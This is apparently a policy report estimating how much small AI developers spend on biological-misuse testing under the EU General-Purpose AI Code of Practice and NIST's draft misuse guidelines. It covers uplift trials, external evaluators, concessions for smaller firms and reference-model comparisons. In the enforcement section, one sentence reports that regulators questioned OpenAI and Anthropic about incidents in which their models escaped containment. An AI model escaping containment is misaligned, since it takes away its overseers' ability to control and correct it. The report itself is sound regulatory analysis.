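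METR's author therefore suggests joint trials, perhaps twice a year, with cheaper tests of each model in between. AI companies could fund the trials together, or government institutes could run them. If ten developers split $1.9 million equally, each would pay $190,000. METR's author says adding a model to a trial is easy. But participants in the 2025 trial could switch freely between models, so it did not measure each model's effect separately. To measure the effect of its own model, a start-up would need a separate group of volunteers.

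Joint trials are also less suitable for developers that publish their models' weights. The proposal relies on companies being able to tighten their safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, and they can't do that for copies that other people may already have.

Guidance would save a small developer far more by letting it rely on a shared laboratory trial than by explaining how to run one. If guidance recommends a trial without allowing this, the recommendation is almost entirely an added cost.

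### Safeguards, paperwork and legal doubt

Safeguards cost money to build as well as to test. METR's author believes that recent classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous CBRN content, probably took teams of software engineers months to develop, but he gives no price. He advises companies to build them before a trial shows that they are needed, partly because early use gives developers time to make the model refuse fewer legitimate scientific questions. A published method can save a firm the work of designing attacks on its own safeguards, but not the work of building the filter. If the method calls for more protection than the firm has, it adds a new expense.

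The Code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form to reduce paperwork, which the European think tank interface describes as user-friendly. The Future Society's €360,000 figure consists of roughly €330,000 for the quality management system and €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation, so even a perfect form could save little more than €30,000. The Commission's planned reference procedure might reduce some of the remaining cost by showing firms how to organise their assessments.

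These two figures are rough. The Future Society took them from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which covered high-risk AI systems such as those used in regulated products, not general-purpose models, and applied the same amount to models of every size.

None of these budgets includes the cost of legal uncertainty, which may exceed all the other costs for a small firm. A developer that doesn't know how much testing is enough may hire lawyers, run extra tests or postpone a release. If all sales at the 60-person start-up described earlier, which sells €20 million a year, depended on a new model, a one-month delay could cost it up to €1.7 million. Guidance that prevented such a delay could save the firm more than The Future Society's estimate of the cost of the whole assessment.

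A published method can do this only if the authority that enforces the law accepts it. Following voluntary American guidelines may help a firm make its case to the Commission, but the Commission doesn't have to agree.

### When the savings exceed the added costs

The earlier comparison of design and running costs assumed that guidance would replace the whole design cost. A fuller version allows for partial savings and includes paperwork:

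Net saving = s × D + t × M − A

D is again the design cost, and M is the cost of the paperwork. Guidance removes a share s of D and a share t of M, where s and t are between 0 and 1. A is the cost of the steps that the guidance requires and the firm would not otherwise take.

| Cost | Usual effect of a published method | Where it enters the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling and test design | Reduces it, most of all if the tests are public | s × D |
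| Expert staff | Leaves it, or adds to it if the method needs more experts | A |
| Computing and elicitation | Leaves it, or adds to it if the method needs more or stronger runs | A |
| External evaluators | Adds to it for a firm that would not have hired any, though fees may fall | A |
| Human uplift studies | Adds to it, unless the firm can rely on a shared study | A |
| Safeguards and their testing | Reduces test design, but leaves or adds to the cost of building them | s × D and A |
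| Documentation | Reduces it | t × M |
| Legal uncertainty | Reduces it if the regulator accepts the method | Outside the formula |

Suppose D is €400,000, M is €200,000, and s and t are both 0.5. Guidance then removes €200,000 of design cost and €100,000 of paperwork. If the firm needs no extra steps, A is zero and the firm saves the full €300,000. If the extra steps cost €250,000, it saves €50,000. If they cost €500,000, it loses €200,000. A laboratory trial like the one in 2025 would cost far more than guidance could save, because D and M total only €600,000.

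For a large laboratory, A is probably close to zero, because the laboratory already takes most of the steps. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that risk assessment is already part of planning a very expensive training run, so compliance would be a small fraction of development costs. His argument depends on the rules reaching only giant companies and their partners, and he expects almost no other firm to be capable of the largest training runs. The European threshold is a tenth of the one he discusses, so the argument doesn't cover every developer with European duties. The 2025 trial offers some support for his view of the giants, since the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund it and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with its design and operations.

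The same guidance can therefore save both kinds of firm money and still widen the cost gap between them. In the example, a small developer with €250,000 of extra steps saves €50,000, while a large laboratory with none saves €300,000, so the large laboratory's cost advantage grows by €250,000. The small developer saves more as a share of revenue, at 0.5 percent of €10 million compared with 0.003 percent of €10 billion. But if the extra steps cost €500,000, the small developer loses 2 percent of its revenue, while the large laboratory still saves €300,000.

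The large laboratory may save less than the example suggests. It has probably already paid for its test design, so a public method would save it only future work, and it might have to rewrite its reports to fit a new template. The gap would then grow by less, and could even shrink if the small developer's extra steps were cheap enough.

Guidance may also bring in money, which the formula ignores. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told NIST in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) that firms following the voluntary guidelines could avoid lawsuits, attract investors and compete better for government contracts. It cites a report by the consultancy Bain, which found that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI had twice the profit impact from their AI work that others did. That may only show that well-run companies are good at both responsible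 AI and making a profit. The institute does not estimate the cost of following the guidelines, so its comments cannot show that the return exceeds that cost.

The result also changes when a firm releases more than one model, because paperwork and extra steps recur. In the example with €250,000 of extra steps, a firm saves €50,000 on its first model. On a second model it saves €100,000 in paperwork but pays another €250,000 for the extra steps, so it loses €100,000 over both models. If the old tests are obsolete by then, however, the firm would have had to pay for new ones without guidance. Updated guidance again saves it half of that cost, so it saves €100,000 over both models. Whether the firm gains or loses can therefore depend on how quickly the publisher replaces obsolete tests.

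## What does the EU Code of Practice require on biological risk, and what does it ease for small firms?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can reduce legal uncertainty in a way that ordinary guidance cannot, because the regulator has accepted it in advance. The European Commission says that it and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Whether a small firm benefits depends on how much work the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires.

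Suppose the 60-person start-up from the earlier examples signs the Code. It is probably an SME, and the EU presumes that its model poses systemic risk.

### The framework and the scenarios

The start-up must finish a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, and at least two weeks before launch. Since the AI Act allows two weeks for the notification, the Framework is due at most six weeks after the model crosses the threshold. A company that has never written one would do well to start earlier.

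Besides the usual contents of a safety framework, the Framework must name who is responsible for the work and estimate when the firm will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates and can draw on forecasts made with other developers, which is a small saving for a company without forecasters. The firm must give the AI Office an unredacted copy and review the Framework at least once a year after launch.

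During training, the start-up runs lighter tests at points it chooses, for example after training has used a certain amount of compute. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The full assessment has to be complete before the model goes on the market.

The chapter, in the copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, requires every signatory, whatever its product, to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of human control, large cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could do. The start-up therefore probably needs at least one scenario in which its model helps a novice and another in which it helps an expert. The Code requires an "appropriate"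 number of scenarios and level of detail but gives no figures.

The start-up also gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model. The Code suggests methods ranging from web searches and literature reviews to panels of experts, so the cost can vary a lot. The findings should be similar for every developer, since the obstacles to making a weapon are the same whichever model an attacker uses. A small firm could therefore reuse whatever the Commission publishes from its CBRN contract.

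### Testing the model

The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations. It lists question sets, task-based tests, red-teaming and human uplift studies as example methods, and signatories choose among them. The Code doesn't require the start-up to pay for a laboratory trial. But the start-up must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for abilities that nobody predicted, so it can't normally rely on a fixed set of questions alone.

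GovAI observes that the current requirements give providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risk. The start-up can therefore choose cheaper tests, but it must justify the choice to the AI Office, which may be harder for a firm with no track record.

Whatever tests the start-up uses, the results must be valid and reproducible. The glossary's examples of good evidence include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and precautions against the model having seen the test questions in training. The testers must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the firm's scenarios could. They may need little more than careful prompting to match a lone amateur, but may have to train the model further on specialist material to match a well-funded group. The start-up can't save money by considering only amateurs,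 because the CBRN category also covers people who already have expertise.

The people who run the tests need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code lists three alternative indicative qualifications: a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience; design of a published test that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or "three years of work-experience" in a directly relevant field. A biosecurity analyst without a doctorate could therefore qualify. The Code sets no minimum team size, so a start-up might manage with one engineer and one or two biologists.

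The firm must give this team enough time, computing power and access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. This is an example, not a strict minimum, but a start-up that allowed only five days would need a good explanation.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a similarly safe or safer model, explained later in this section. The other applies if the firm searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The firm must then take the missing external evaluation into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report to the AI Office why it had no evaluator. High fees are not a listed exception, so a start-up that found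 a qualified evaluator but went ahead without one because of the fee would be taking a legal risk.

A delayed release could cost the start-up more than the fee. If it waited until the model was ready to open its call for evaluators, the call and the testing would together take 40 business days, or eight weeks. With €20 million in yearly sales, all dependent on the new model, it could lose about €3 million in that time. The start-up can avoid most of the delay by looking for evaluators while the model is still in training.

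Signatories must continue working with outsiders after launch. They must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its least restricted version, and publish the criteria for choosing them. They must not train the model on the evaluators' test runs without permission or take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules. A company can meet much of the access requirement by publishing its model's weights, but the start-up sells access online and would have to pay for the evaluators' computing time.

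### Risk tiers, safeguards and the Model Report

The start-up compares its results with risk tiers, the levels of danger it has defined in its Framework. For biological misuse, the tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For a risk outside the compulsory four, the firm could use other criteria if tiers were unsuitable.

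The firm must also leave a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail. This can make weak testing expensive. Suppose a tier begins at a test score of 60 percent and a start-up measures 52 percent. It adds 6 points for abilities its testers may have missed and 3 for later improvements, which makes 61, so it has to treat the tier as reached. A firm with more experienced testers might measure 55 percent on the same model and add only 1 point for missed abilities and the same 3 for improvements, which makes 59. The start-up would then have to pay for safeguards that the other firm could postpone.

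If the risk is not acceptable, the firm has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. Possible safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, and limiting access to vetted people. Signatories must choose safeguards that are robust enough to withstand attackers, given how they release the model. A firm that publishes its weights may have to show that the risk is acceptable even without safeguards, since users can easily remove them.

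The Code also requires signatories to protect their models against theft. At a minimum, they must plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. But a model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. It could save a lot of money for a small firm that trails the best open models.

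The start-up must put all of this in a Safety and Security Model Report and send it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The report justifies the decision to release the model and describes the tests, the scoring, the elicitation and any comparison with human performance. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results. With four biological tests, the start-up would send at least 20 samples, and the AI Office can request more.

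A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send its full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed or they will release a more capable model in less than a month.

### Concessions to SMEs and SMCs

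The chapter mentions smaller companies in five places. Recital (h) states the general principle of simplified compliance, and the other four contain the practical concessions.

| Place in the Code | What an SME or SMC gets | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (h) | Simplified compliance "as proportionate", with possible exemption from some reporting commitments | Follow every commitment that has no stated exemption |
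| Commitment 7 | A less detailed Model Report, to the extent that its size and capacity make this necessary | Submit a report before launch and keep it up to date |
| Measure 8.1, oversight | One member of the supervisory body can oversee risk, in place of a committee | Give someone the responsibility |
| Measure 8.1, support and monitoring | At least one executive has the task, and the text for small firms does not repeat the ban on also running research or product development | Support and monitor the risk work |
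| Measure 8.1, assurance | The supervisory body reviews the risk work from time to time, in place of an internal audit function | Carry out the reviews |
| Appendix 3.5 | The AI Office "may provide support or resources" for external evaluation | Appoint qualified external evaluators, unless one of the general exceptions applies |
| Measure 3.5 | The same offer for monitoring after launch, including evaluators' access | Monitor the model and provide the access |

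The shorter report can't save much, since halving The Future Society's estimate for technical documentation would save at most €15,000. The lighter governance rules probably save more. If the start-up can give the risk role to an existing manager, it saves the salary of the separate executive a larger company would need, say €200,000 a year. But these rules describe only one way of meeting the measure on responsibilities, so any signatory can propose and defend a different arrangement.

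The offer of support could be worth the most to a start-up with a new model, because it concerns the external evaluators' fee. But the Code doesn't guarantee any money or specify who would get help, how much or how quickly, and the AI Office is free to refuse.

None of these concessions lowers the standard of the evaluation. The requirements for rigour, elicitation, staff qualifications and testing time don't depend on company size. The start-up has the same need for external evaluators as Google, but it can describe the results in less detail. In the earlier formula, the concessions reduce the paperwork cost M and some of the management cost, but leave most of the testing cost in place.

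A start-up that used recital (h) to justify weaker biological testing would be relying on the AI Office's goodwill. The recital presents the reporting exemption only as an example, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that simplified compliance should extend to the tests themselves. Words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" also leave room for judgement. But the chapter ties these words to the risk and the method, and a dangerous model isn't safer because its developer is small.

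Small firms can rely more safely on flexibility that is based on risk. According to the recitals of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a signatory can use a method below the state of the art if that method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A start-up whose model failed an easy question set might therefore be able to skip the harder tests. The Code also describes identifying the best methods as an "evolving challenge", and signatories agree that cheaper alternatives deserve wider use if they achieve equal or better safety. In both cases the firm must provide the proof, and showing that a method is cheaper and equally safe can itself be expensive.

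It is unclear whether any company uses the concessions. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow are far too large to be SMEs or SMCs. Some of the others could qualify, such as Pleias, a French start-up that trains small language models, and Bria AI, which makes image generators, but the list doesn't include the staff numbers, turnover or ownership needed to confirm this. The safety chapter matters only to the few signatories with a systemic-risk model. Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models, is the signatory most likely to be near both the SMC size limit and the systemic-risk threshold, but its SMC status would depend on its latest accounts.

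### The route for similarly safe or safer models

The Code also lets firms of any size skip some work. If a firm can show that its new model poses no more of a given risk than a model that has already passed, the new model counts as a "similarly safe or safer model". The firm makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for biological misuse but not for cyber-attacks.

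The signatory first needs a model to compare against, which the Code calls a safe reference model. That model must either have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025, or have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, in which case the AI Office must also have received its Model Report. There must also be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

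The signatory must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, which means knowing enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this visibility for the signatory's own models and for any model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.

After identifying the new model's risks, the signatory must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. It then runs light benchmarks, which are quick tests that a computer can score, on general ability and abilities specific to the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference on any of them, within a negligible margin of error, although the signatory can disregard small improvements that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known differences in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would make the new model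 materially more dangerous.

The benchmarks can be cheap, but small ones may not be precise enough. If two models each get about 60 percent on 500 questions, the difference between their scores has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500), or 6 percentage points. With 5,000 questions, the margin falls to about 2 points. The uncertainty is usually lower than this because both models answer the same questions. The Code doesn't define "negligible", but it requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in the signatory's knowledge of the reference model. A firm that knows less about the reference model should therefore expect its new model to need a score further below the reference model's.

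If a model passes for a given risk, the firm doesn't need external evaluators to assess that risk before launch, and doesn't have to give them free access afterwards. If the model passes for every risk the firm has identified, the firm doesn't have to send the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months. It may not have to publish a summary of the report either. But the chapter contains no general exemption from internal evaluations, so the firm can't assume that light benchmarks replace them.

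This limits the savings. By The Future Society's figures, assessing a model at 10^25 FLOP costs roughly €980,000, and external evaluators account for about 14 percent of that. Removing them would save at most that 14 percent, even if the model passed for every risk. The time saved could be worth more, since the firm wouldn't have to wait for an outside team.

#### A first model and a rival's open weights

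The route is easiest for a company that already has an assessed model. OpenAI or Google can release a smaller, cheaper version of a model that passed and use the original as the reference. The start-up in the example has no such model. Even if one of its older, smaller models met the formal conditions, it would be of little use as a reference because the new model would almost certainly score higher.

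Nothing in the Code prevents a signatory from using a rival's model. The Code assumes that a signatory has visibility into its own models and, separately, into models about which it has all the necessary information. The second group would be redundant if it didn't include other companies' models. A rival's closed model, with secret weights and training methods, would almost never qualify without the rival's cooperation, but an open-weight model might.

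Llama 3.1 405B, for example, meets the date condition because Meta published its weights in July 2024. The start-up can download the model, run any test on it and read Meta's technical paper. But the start-up would still lack some information that a full assessment requires, such as details of the training data, so it couldn't rely on the automatic assumption of visibility. It would have to argue that it knew enough anyway and allow a wider safety margin for the gaps. The argument is plausible, but it would need legal and technical work, and the AI Office might reject it.

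An open model released after 10 July 2025 faces a stricter test. It must have completed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. Mistral AI has signed the Code and often publishes weights, so one of its models could qualify if it met both conditions. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have released many well-known open models, are not on the list of signatories, so the start-up would have no obvious way to show that their recent models qualified. It might not know whether a signatory's model qualified either, because signatories only have to publish summaries where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

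The greatest difficulty is commercial, because a model that scores no higher than one from 2024 on general ability may be hard to sell in 2026 unless it is much cheaper, works better in a particular language or handles private data more securely. A start-up that sells its model as smarter than the open alternatives can't use them as references. A firm that does heavy fine-tuning has the same problem. It already has the original model's weights, but it usually spends that much compute to make the model better.

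Relying on a rival's model also creates a continuing risk, because the start-up cannot control when that model stops being a safe reference. Llama could lose that status if researchers found that it made biological attacks much easier. The start-up would then have six months to find another reference model or complete all the work it had skipped, including external evaluation. The route therefore suits a small firm that wants to sell an efficient model well behind the frontier, but helps much less if the firm is trying to catch up.

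### What signing secures

A company that signs the Code commits to following it, but following it does not by itself guarantee compliance with the law. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* points out that the Code includes this reservation in one of its stated objectives. The AI Office could accept the start-up's choice of method and still find its biological tests too weak.

Enforcement so far shows that signing the Code doesn't prevent scrutiny. In late August 2026, about three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety, external evaluations and monitoring after launch. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission didn't name the recipients of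 the safety requests, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the document was harder than its title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

After signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic received questions about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. Some of these questions came from the AI Act's scientific panel, independent experts appointed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. A small signatory should therefore keep good records of its biological tests, even though it can send a shorter Model Report. The Code requires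 signatories to keep the main documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

The Code is also temporary, because European standards will eventually replace it. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives their expected date as August 2027 or later. A start-up that builds its procedures around the Code in 2026 may have to revise them within a few years. The cost will depend on how closely the standards follow the Code.

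A start-up that doesn't sign the Code avoids commitments that go further than the Act requires, but defending its own method for assessing biological risk could take many hours of expensive legal and scientific advice. A small firm that has to assess CBRN risk anyway will probably spend less by following the Code, unless its case is unusually simple.

### Explanations since the Code

The AI Office has since published several documents that explain parts of the chapter. One source of explanation is the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs. Its third meeting covered forecasts of future capabilities and scenarios for harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

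The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, was more relevant to biological misuse. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office explained how developers could study the way people use a model after launch and feed the findings into their risk assessments. Such monitoring can reveal suspicious scientific requests that testers didn't anticipate. For the start-up, most of the cost would come from building the system and having someone qualified review the results. Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, argues that the burden will be heavier for small providers, because they rarely have separate teams for monitoring and copyright compliance, and that the gap between small and large signatories will tend to widen. It gives no figures, but its reasoning is plausible because fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller firms.

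Participants at the same meeting discussed marginal-risk clauses, which are provisions in a developer's Framework that let it go ahead with a riskier model because competitors have already released potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office insisted that developers use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. According to Digital Magazin, a developer must also document which rival model it is using for comparison and which checks it still carries out. The AI Office has not yet settled on a method for judging marginal-risk claims.

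The start-up can use the similarly safe route only if the rival model it compares itself with has acceptable risks. Arguing that its own model adds no biological risk because a stronger open model is already available would not be enough. The AI Office is much less receptive to marginal-risk clauses because they assume that the rival model may be unsafe.

Experts from 19 organisations attended a workshop on external evaluators on 15 July 2026. The AI Office presented a draft system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the developer, including financial and management independence. In October it published the European Commission report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which it said reflects its current views and may change.

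A clear scoring system would save the start-up some of the work of checking evaluators and reduce the risk of paying for a test that the AI Office later discounts. It could also raise prices, because strict independence rules could exclude biosecurity testers who have business ties with large laboratories. The start-up would then have fewer testers to choose from, but it could more easily show that it had searched for a suitable one without success.

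The most detailed explanation is of Commitment 8, on who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets it using legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities. It also covers the EU principle of proportionality, which could help small firms argue for simpler arrangements. A 60-person company could use the checklist in place of some legal advice, but it would still have to work out how to test its model for biological misuse.

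Official help on that question is at an earlier stage. When the scientific panel met on 23 November 2026, it was still discussing the scope of its first work on evaluations and CBRN risks. The AI Office was also looking for experts to advise it on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. In these evaluations, outside testers usually work inside the developer, which would be much easier for a company with thousands of staff to accommodate than for one with 60. For now, a small signatory has to decide for itself which biological tests are good enough, and it may find out whether the AI Office agrees only after submitting its Model Report.

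## What does the US standards agency's guidance on misuse risk offer a small developer?

The European Commission endorsed a code of practice for AI testing in 2025, but no American regulator has done so. The nearest US text is NIST's voluntary guidelines on misuse risk, AI 800-1. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and does not appear to have finished the guidelines since. The draft is most useful to a small developer for its advice on the order of testing, which is to run cheap tests first and reserve expensive ones for models that give cause for concern.

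### Seven objectives and twenty practices

The guidelines concern "dual-use foundation models". NIST defines these as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. A chatbot with 3 billion parameters is too small to count. The developer of a larger model has to do some testing for dangerous abilities to find out whether the guidelines cover it.

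The second draft has seven objectives and 20 practices for reaching them. Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of records to keep, 36 in all. NIST presents the practices as examples. A developer can choose another method, but NIST then suggests documenting it in similar detail and explaining why it works at least as well. Writing that explanation can take a small team longer than following the original practice.

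| Objective | What a small team could do from the text alone | What still needs specialists or money |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse | Gather public evidence about similar models and list possible attackers and harms | Estimating how likely each attack is and how much the model would help |
| 2. Plan to manage the risk | Write down which safeguards go with which abilities, and how the firm decides on a release | Showing that the planned safeguards are adequate |
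| 3. Protect the model from theft, if necessary | Limit staff access to the weights and follow existing federal cybersecurity guidance | Hiring people to try to break in |
| 4. Measure the risk | Run existing question sets and compare the scores with another model's | Expert red-teaming, uplift studies and attacks on safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate the risk before release | Release in stages and leave a margin of safety | Building filters and proving that they work |
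| 6. Monitor and respond | Publish a channel for reports and a promise not to sue good-faith researchers | Automated detection, qualified reviewers and rewards for people who find flaws |
| 7. Disclose practices | Write a transparency report from the lists of records | Deciding which biological findings are too sensitive to publish |

The work in the middle column is mostly writing and routine computing. A start-up with no biologist could finish much of it in a few weeks and have a respectable file to show a customer. But the file would provide little evidence about whether the model is dangerous unless somebody qualified had also worked on objectives 1 and 4.

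### Cheap tests and borrowed evidence

For objective 4, NIST advises developers to consider automated or otherwise inexpensive tests first, and to pay for more precise ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk. A firm with a weak model could therefore stop after the inexpensive tests. The EU Code's rules on open-ended testing and external evaluators make that harder.

An appendix to the guidance helps a small developer decide what a cheap test can show. It sorts tests by how they relate to the misuse they stand in for. The closest match is a test of the attacker's own task, which is rarely safe to run in biology. A safe proxy replaces the dangerous agent with a harmless one that has similar properties. Other tests cover one step of the process, or a different task that needs similar skills. If a model fails at one necessary step, it will probably fail at the whole process, but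 success shows only that this step isn't an obstacle. The developer still needs an expert to identify the necessary steps.

NIST's advice aimed most directly at small firms is proxy model comparison, in which a developer compares its model with a widely used one whose risks people understand better. NIST describes this as "especially valuable for organizations with limited resources". In its example, laboratory uplift studies found that model A gave enough help to matter. The developer of model B finds that B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and might conclude that B's risk is manageable.

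At the prices in the earlier example, asking both models 1,000 questions ten times each would cost only about $1,000. The reasoning in NIST's example is weaker than the method, though. Suppose A scores 60 percent and B scores 45 percent on 300 questions. The margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so B is weaker. But the study of A shows only that a model scoring 60 percent helps novices. Models might start to help novices at 40 percent, in which case B is dangerous too. It would be better to compare B with a model that scored 55 percent and gave novices no meaningful help in a good study.

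The EU Code avoids this mistake because it requires a "similarly safe or safer model" to match a reference model whose own risk is acceptable. A start-up that used NIST's example in its EU paperwork would probably have to start again with a different reference model.

Good references are scarce, and the best public candidate is the 2025 laboratory trial, which found no clear benefit from AI tools. A firm whose model scored below every model in that trial could reasonably cite it, though the trial was too small to rule out a real effect.

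A cheap comparison also depends on elicitation. NIST tells developers to allow for any gap between their own elicitation and what an attacker could manage, but gives no way to calculate the allowance. A small team that can't afford much elicitation has to guess how much to add to its score.

### What the biological appendix leaves to experts

The second draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse gives a small team a starting list of threats. It describes three kinds of attacker outside governments: an organised violent group with some money and perhaps access to a laboratory, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It also gives three scenarios: a known agent that spreads between people, a known chemical or non-spreading agent released in a crowded place, and a new or enhanced agent. A firm might otherwise have paid a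 consultant to draw up these nine combinations.

NIST says that detailed threat profiles are mainly necessary when a model may increase what attackers can do. Other developers can typically use simpler approaches, such as comparing their model with a better-known one. This is a larger concession than any the EU Code makes based on a developer's size, but it depends on the model's risk, so a small firm with a very capable model doesn't qualify.

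For each scenario, such a firm has to judge how bad the harm would be, how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do, and how likely the model is to remove a particular obstacle. NIST suggests a panel of scientists and security specialists, and mentions the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Six experts working three days each at $1,500 a day would cost $27,000, which a funded start-up could afford. Finding six who are free and understand both biology and AI may be harder.

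These judgements also need intelligence about real attackers, which a company can't easily buy. NIST says government agencies hold this information and can provide suitable threat profiles, but it leaves the details of combining public and private expertise to possible future work. Large companies have closer contact with the government. TechTarget's *News brief* reported that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the institute that wrote the guidelines, would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, with cybersecurity threats in mind. The guidelines don't explain how a 60-person company could ask for similar help on biology.

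NIST gives practical advice on uplift studies. It recommends testing participants' skills at the start instead of relying on what they claim, keeping the two groups from sharing information, letting people try a laboratory task several times, and looking at the best performers as well as the average. One unusually successful novice may matter more than a small rise in the mean.

However, the guidance leaves the most expensive decision open. NIST says a study should be large enough to rule out "concerning effect sizes" but doesn't say how large an effect is concerning. In the earlier example of a volunteer study, looking for a 10-point rise in success instead of a 30-point one made the study eight times as big. A firm could defend either choice under these guidelines.

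The appendix is less strict about safeguards. According to NIST, basic restrictions on online access and checks on users can manage many chemical and biological risks, because they keep out unsophisticated attackers. A developer may not need the highest level of security for its weights unless its own assessment identifies a threat from well-resourced thieves. The appendix also sorts abilities by how much legitimate use they have. Help with reading the literature might need only an identity check and monitoring, while help with laboratory work might also require proof of institutional affiliation. A start-up can adopt this scheme almost unchanged, but it needs staff to check the proof.

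### Marginal risk, open weights and fine-tuners

The guidelines' focus on marginal risk tends to favour small developers, since a firm behind the frontier usually adds less risk than the leader. NIST notes that the added risk also depends on the attacker. A professional laboratory may be able to make a known pathogen without AI, so a model changes little for it, but the same model could help an amateur a lot.

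The hard part is deciding what attackers already have. Suppose a start-up publishes the weights of a model that is only as capable as a rival's online service. The rival's model refuses dangerous questions and its owner can ban users, but anyone can remove the refusals from the start-up's model. The two models would get the same score on a knowledge test, but the start-up's release could still add a great deal of risk. A fair comparison includes only the versions that an attacker could use.

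If each new model is judged against those already on the market, ten small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any developer exceeding its own limit. No single firm can solve this problem. The EU's AI Office limits marginal-risk clauses, which makes it stricter on this point than NIST.

Publishing weights changes which parts of the guidelines cost money. Theft matters little for a model that the firm intends to give away, so most of objective 3 no longer applies. The firm also spends less on monitoring because it can't see what people do with their copies, though NIST suggests keeping a channel for reports of misuse and working with the platforms that host the model. But the firm has to be surer of the model's safety before release, since it can't recall the weights. NIST proposes offering the model online first to learn how people use it, which delays the release and means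 paying for servers.

NIST recommends that a company fine-tuning someone else's model start from the information the original developer has shared, then concentrate on safeguards and monitoring. For example, a firm that adapts an open model for hospitals could read the original's safety report, check that its own version still refuses dangerous requests, and set up a way for customers to report problems. This takes far less work than a full assessment, but it works only if the original developer published something useful, which NIST can request but not require.

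### What the consultation changed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In response, the agency made the text longer and more flexible. It added the appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological risk, and cyber risk, and put more emphasis on marginal risk, developers of open models and firms along the supply chain.

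In *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), RAND asked for more specific recommendations on threat profiles, risk thresholds and bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The biological appendix meets much of the request on threat profiles. On bounties, the second draft still has only two short recommendations, to set up a programme and to copy what software companies do. On thresholds, NIST leaves each organisation to apply its own tolerance for risk.

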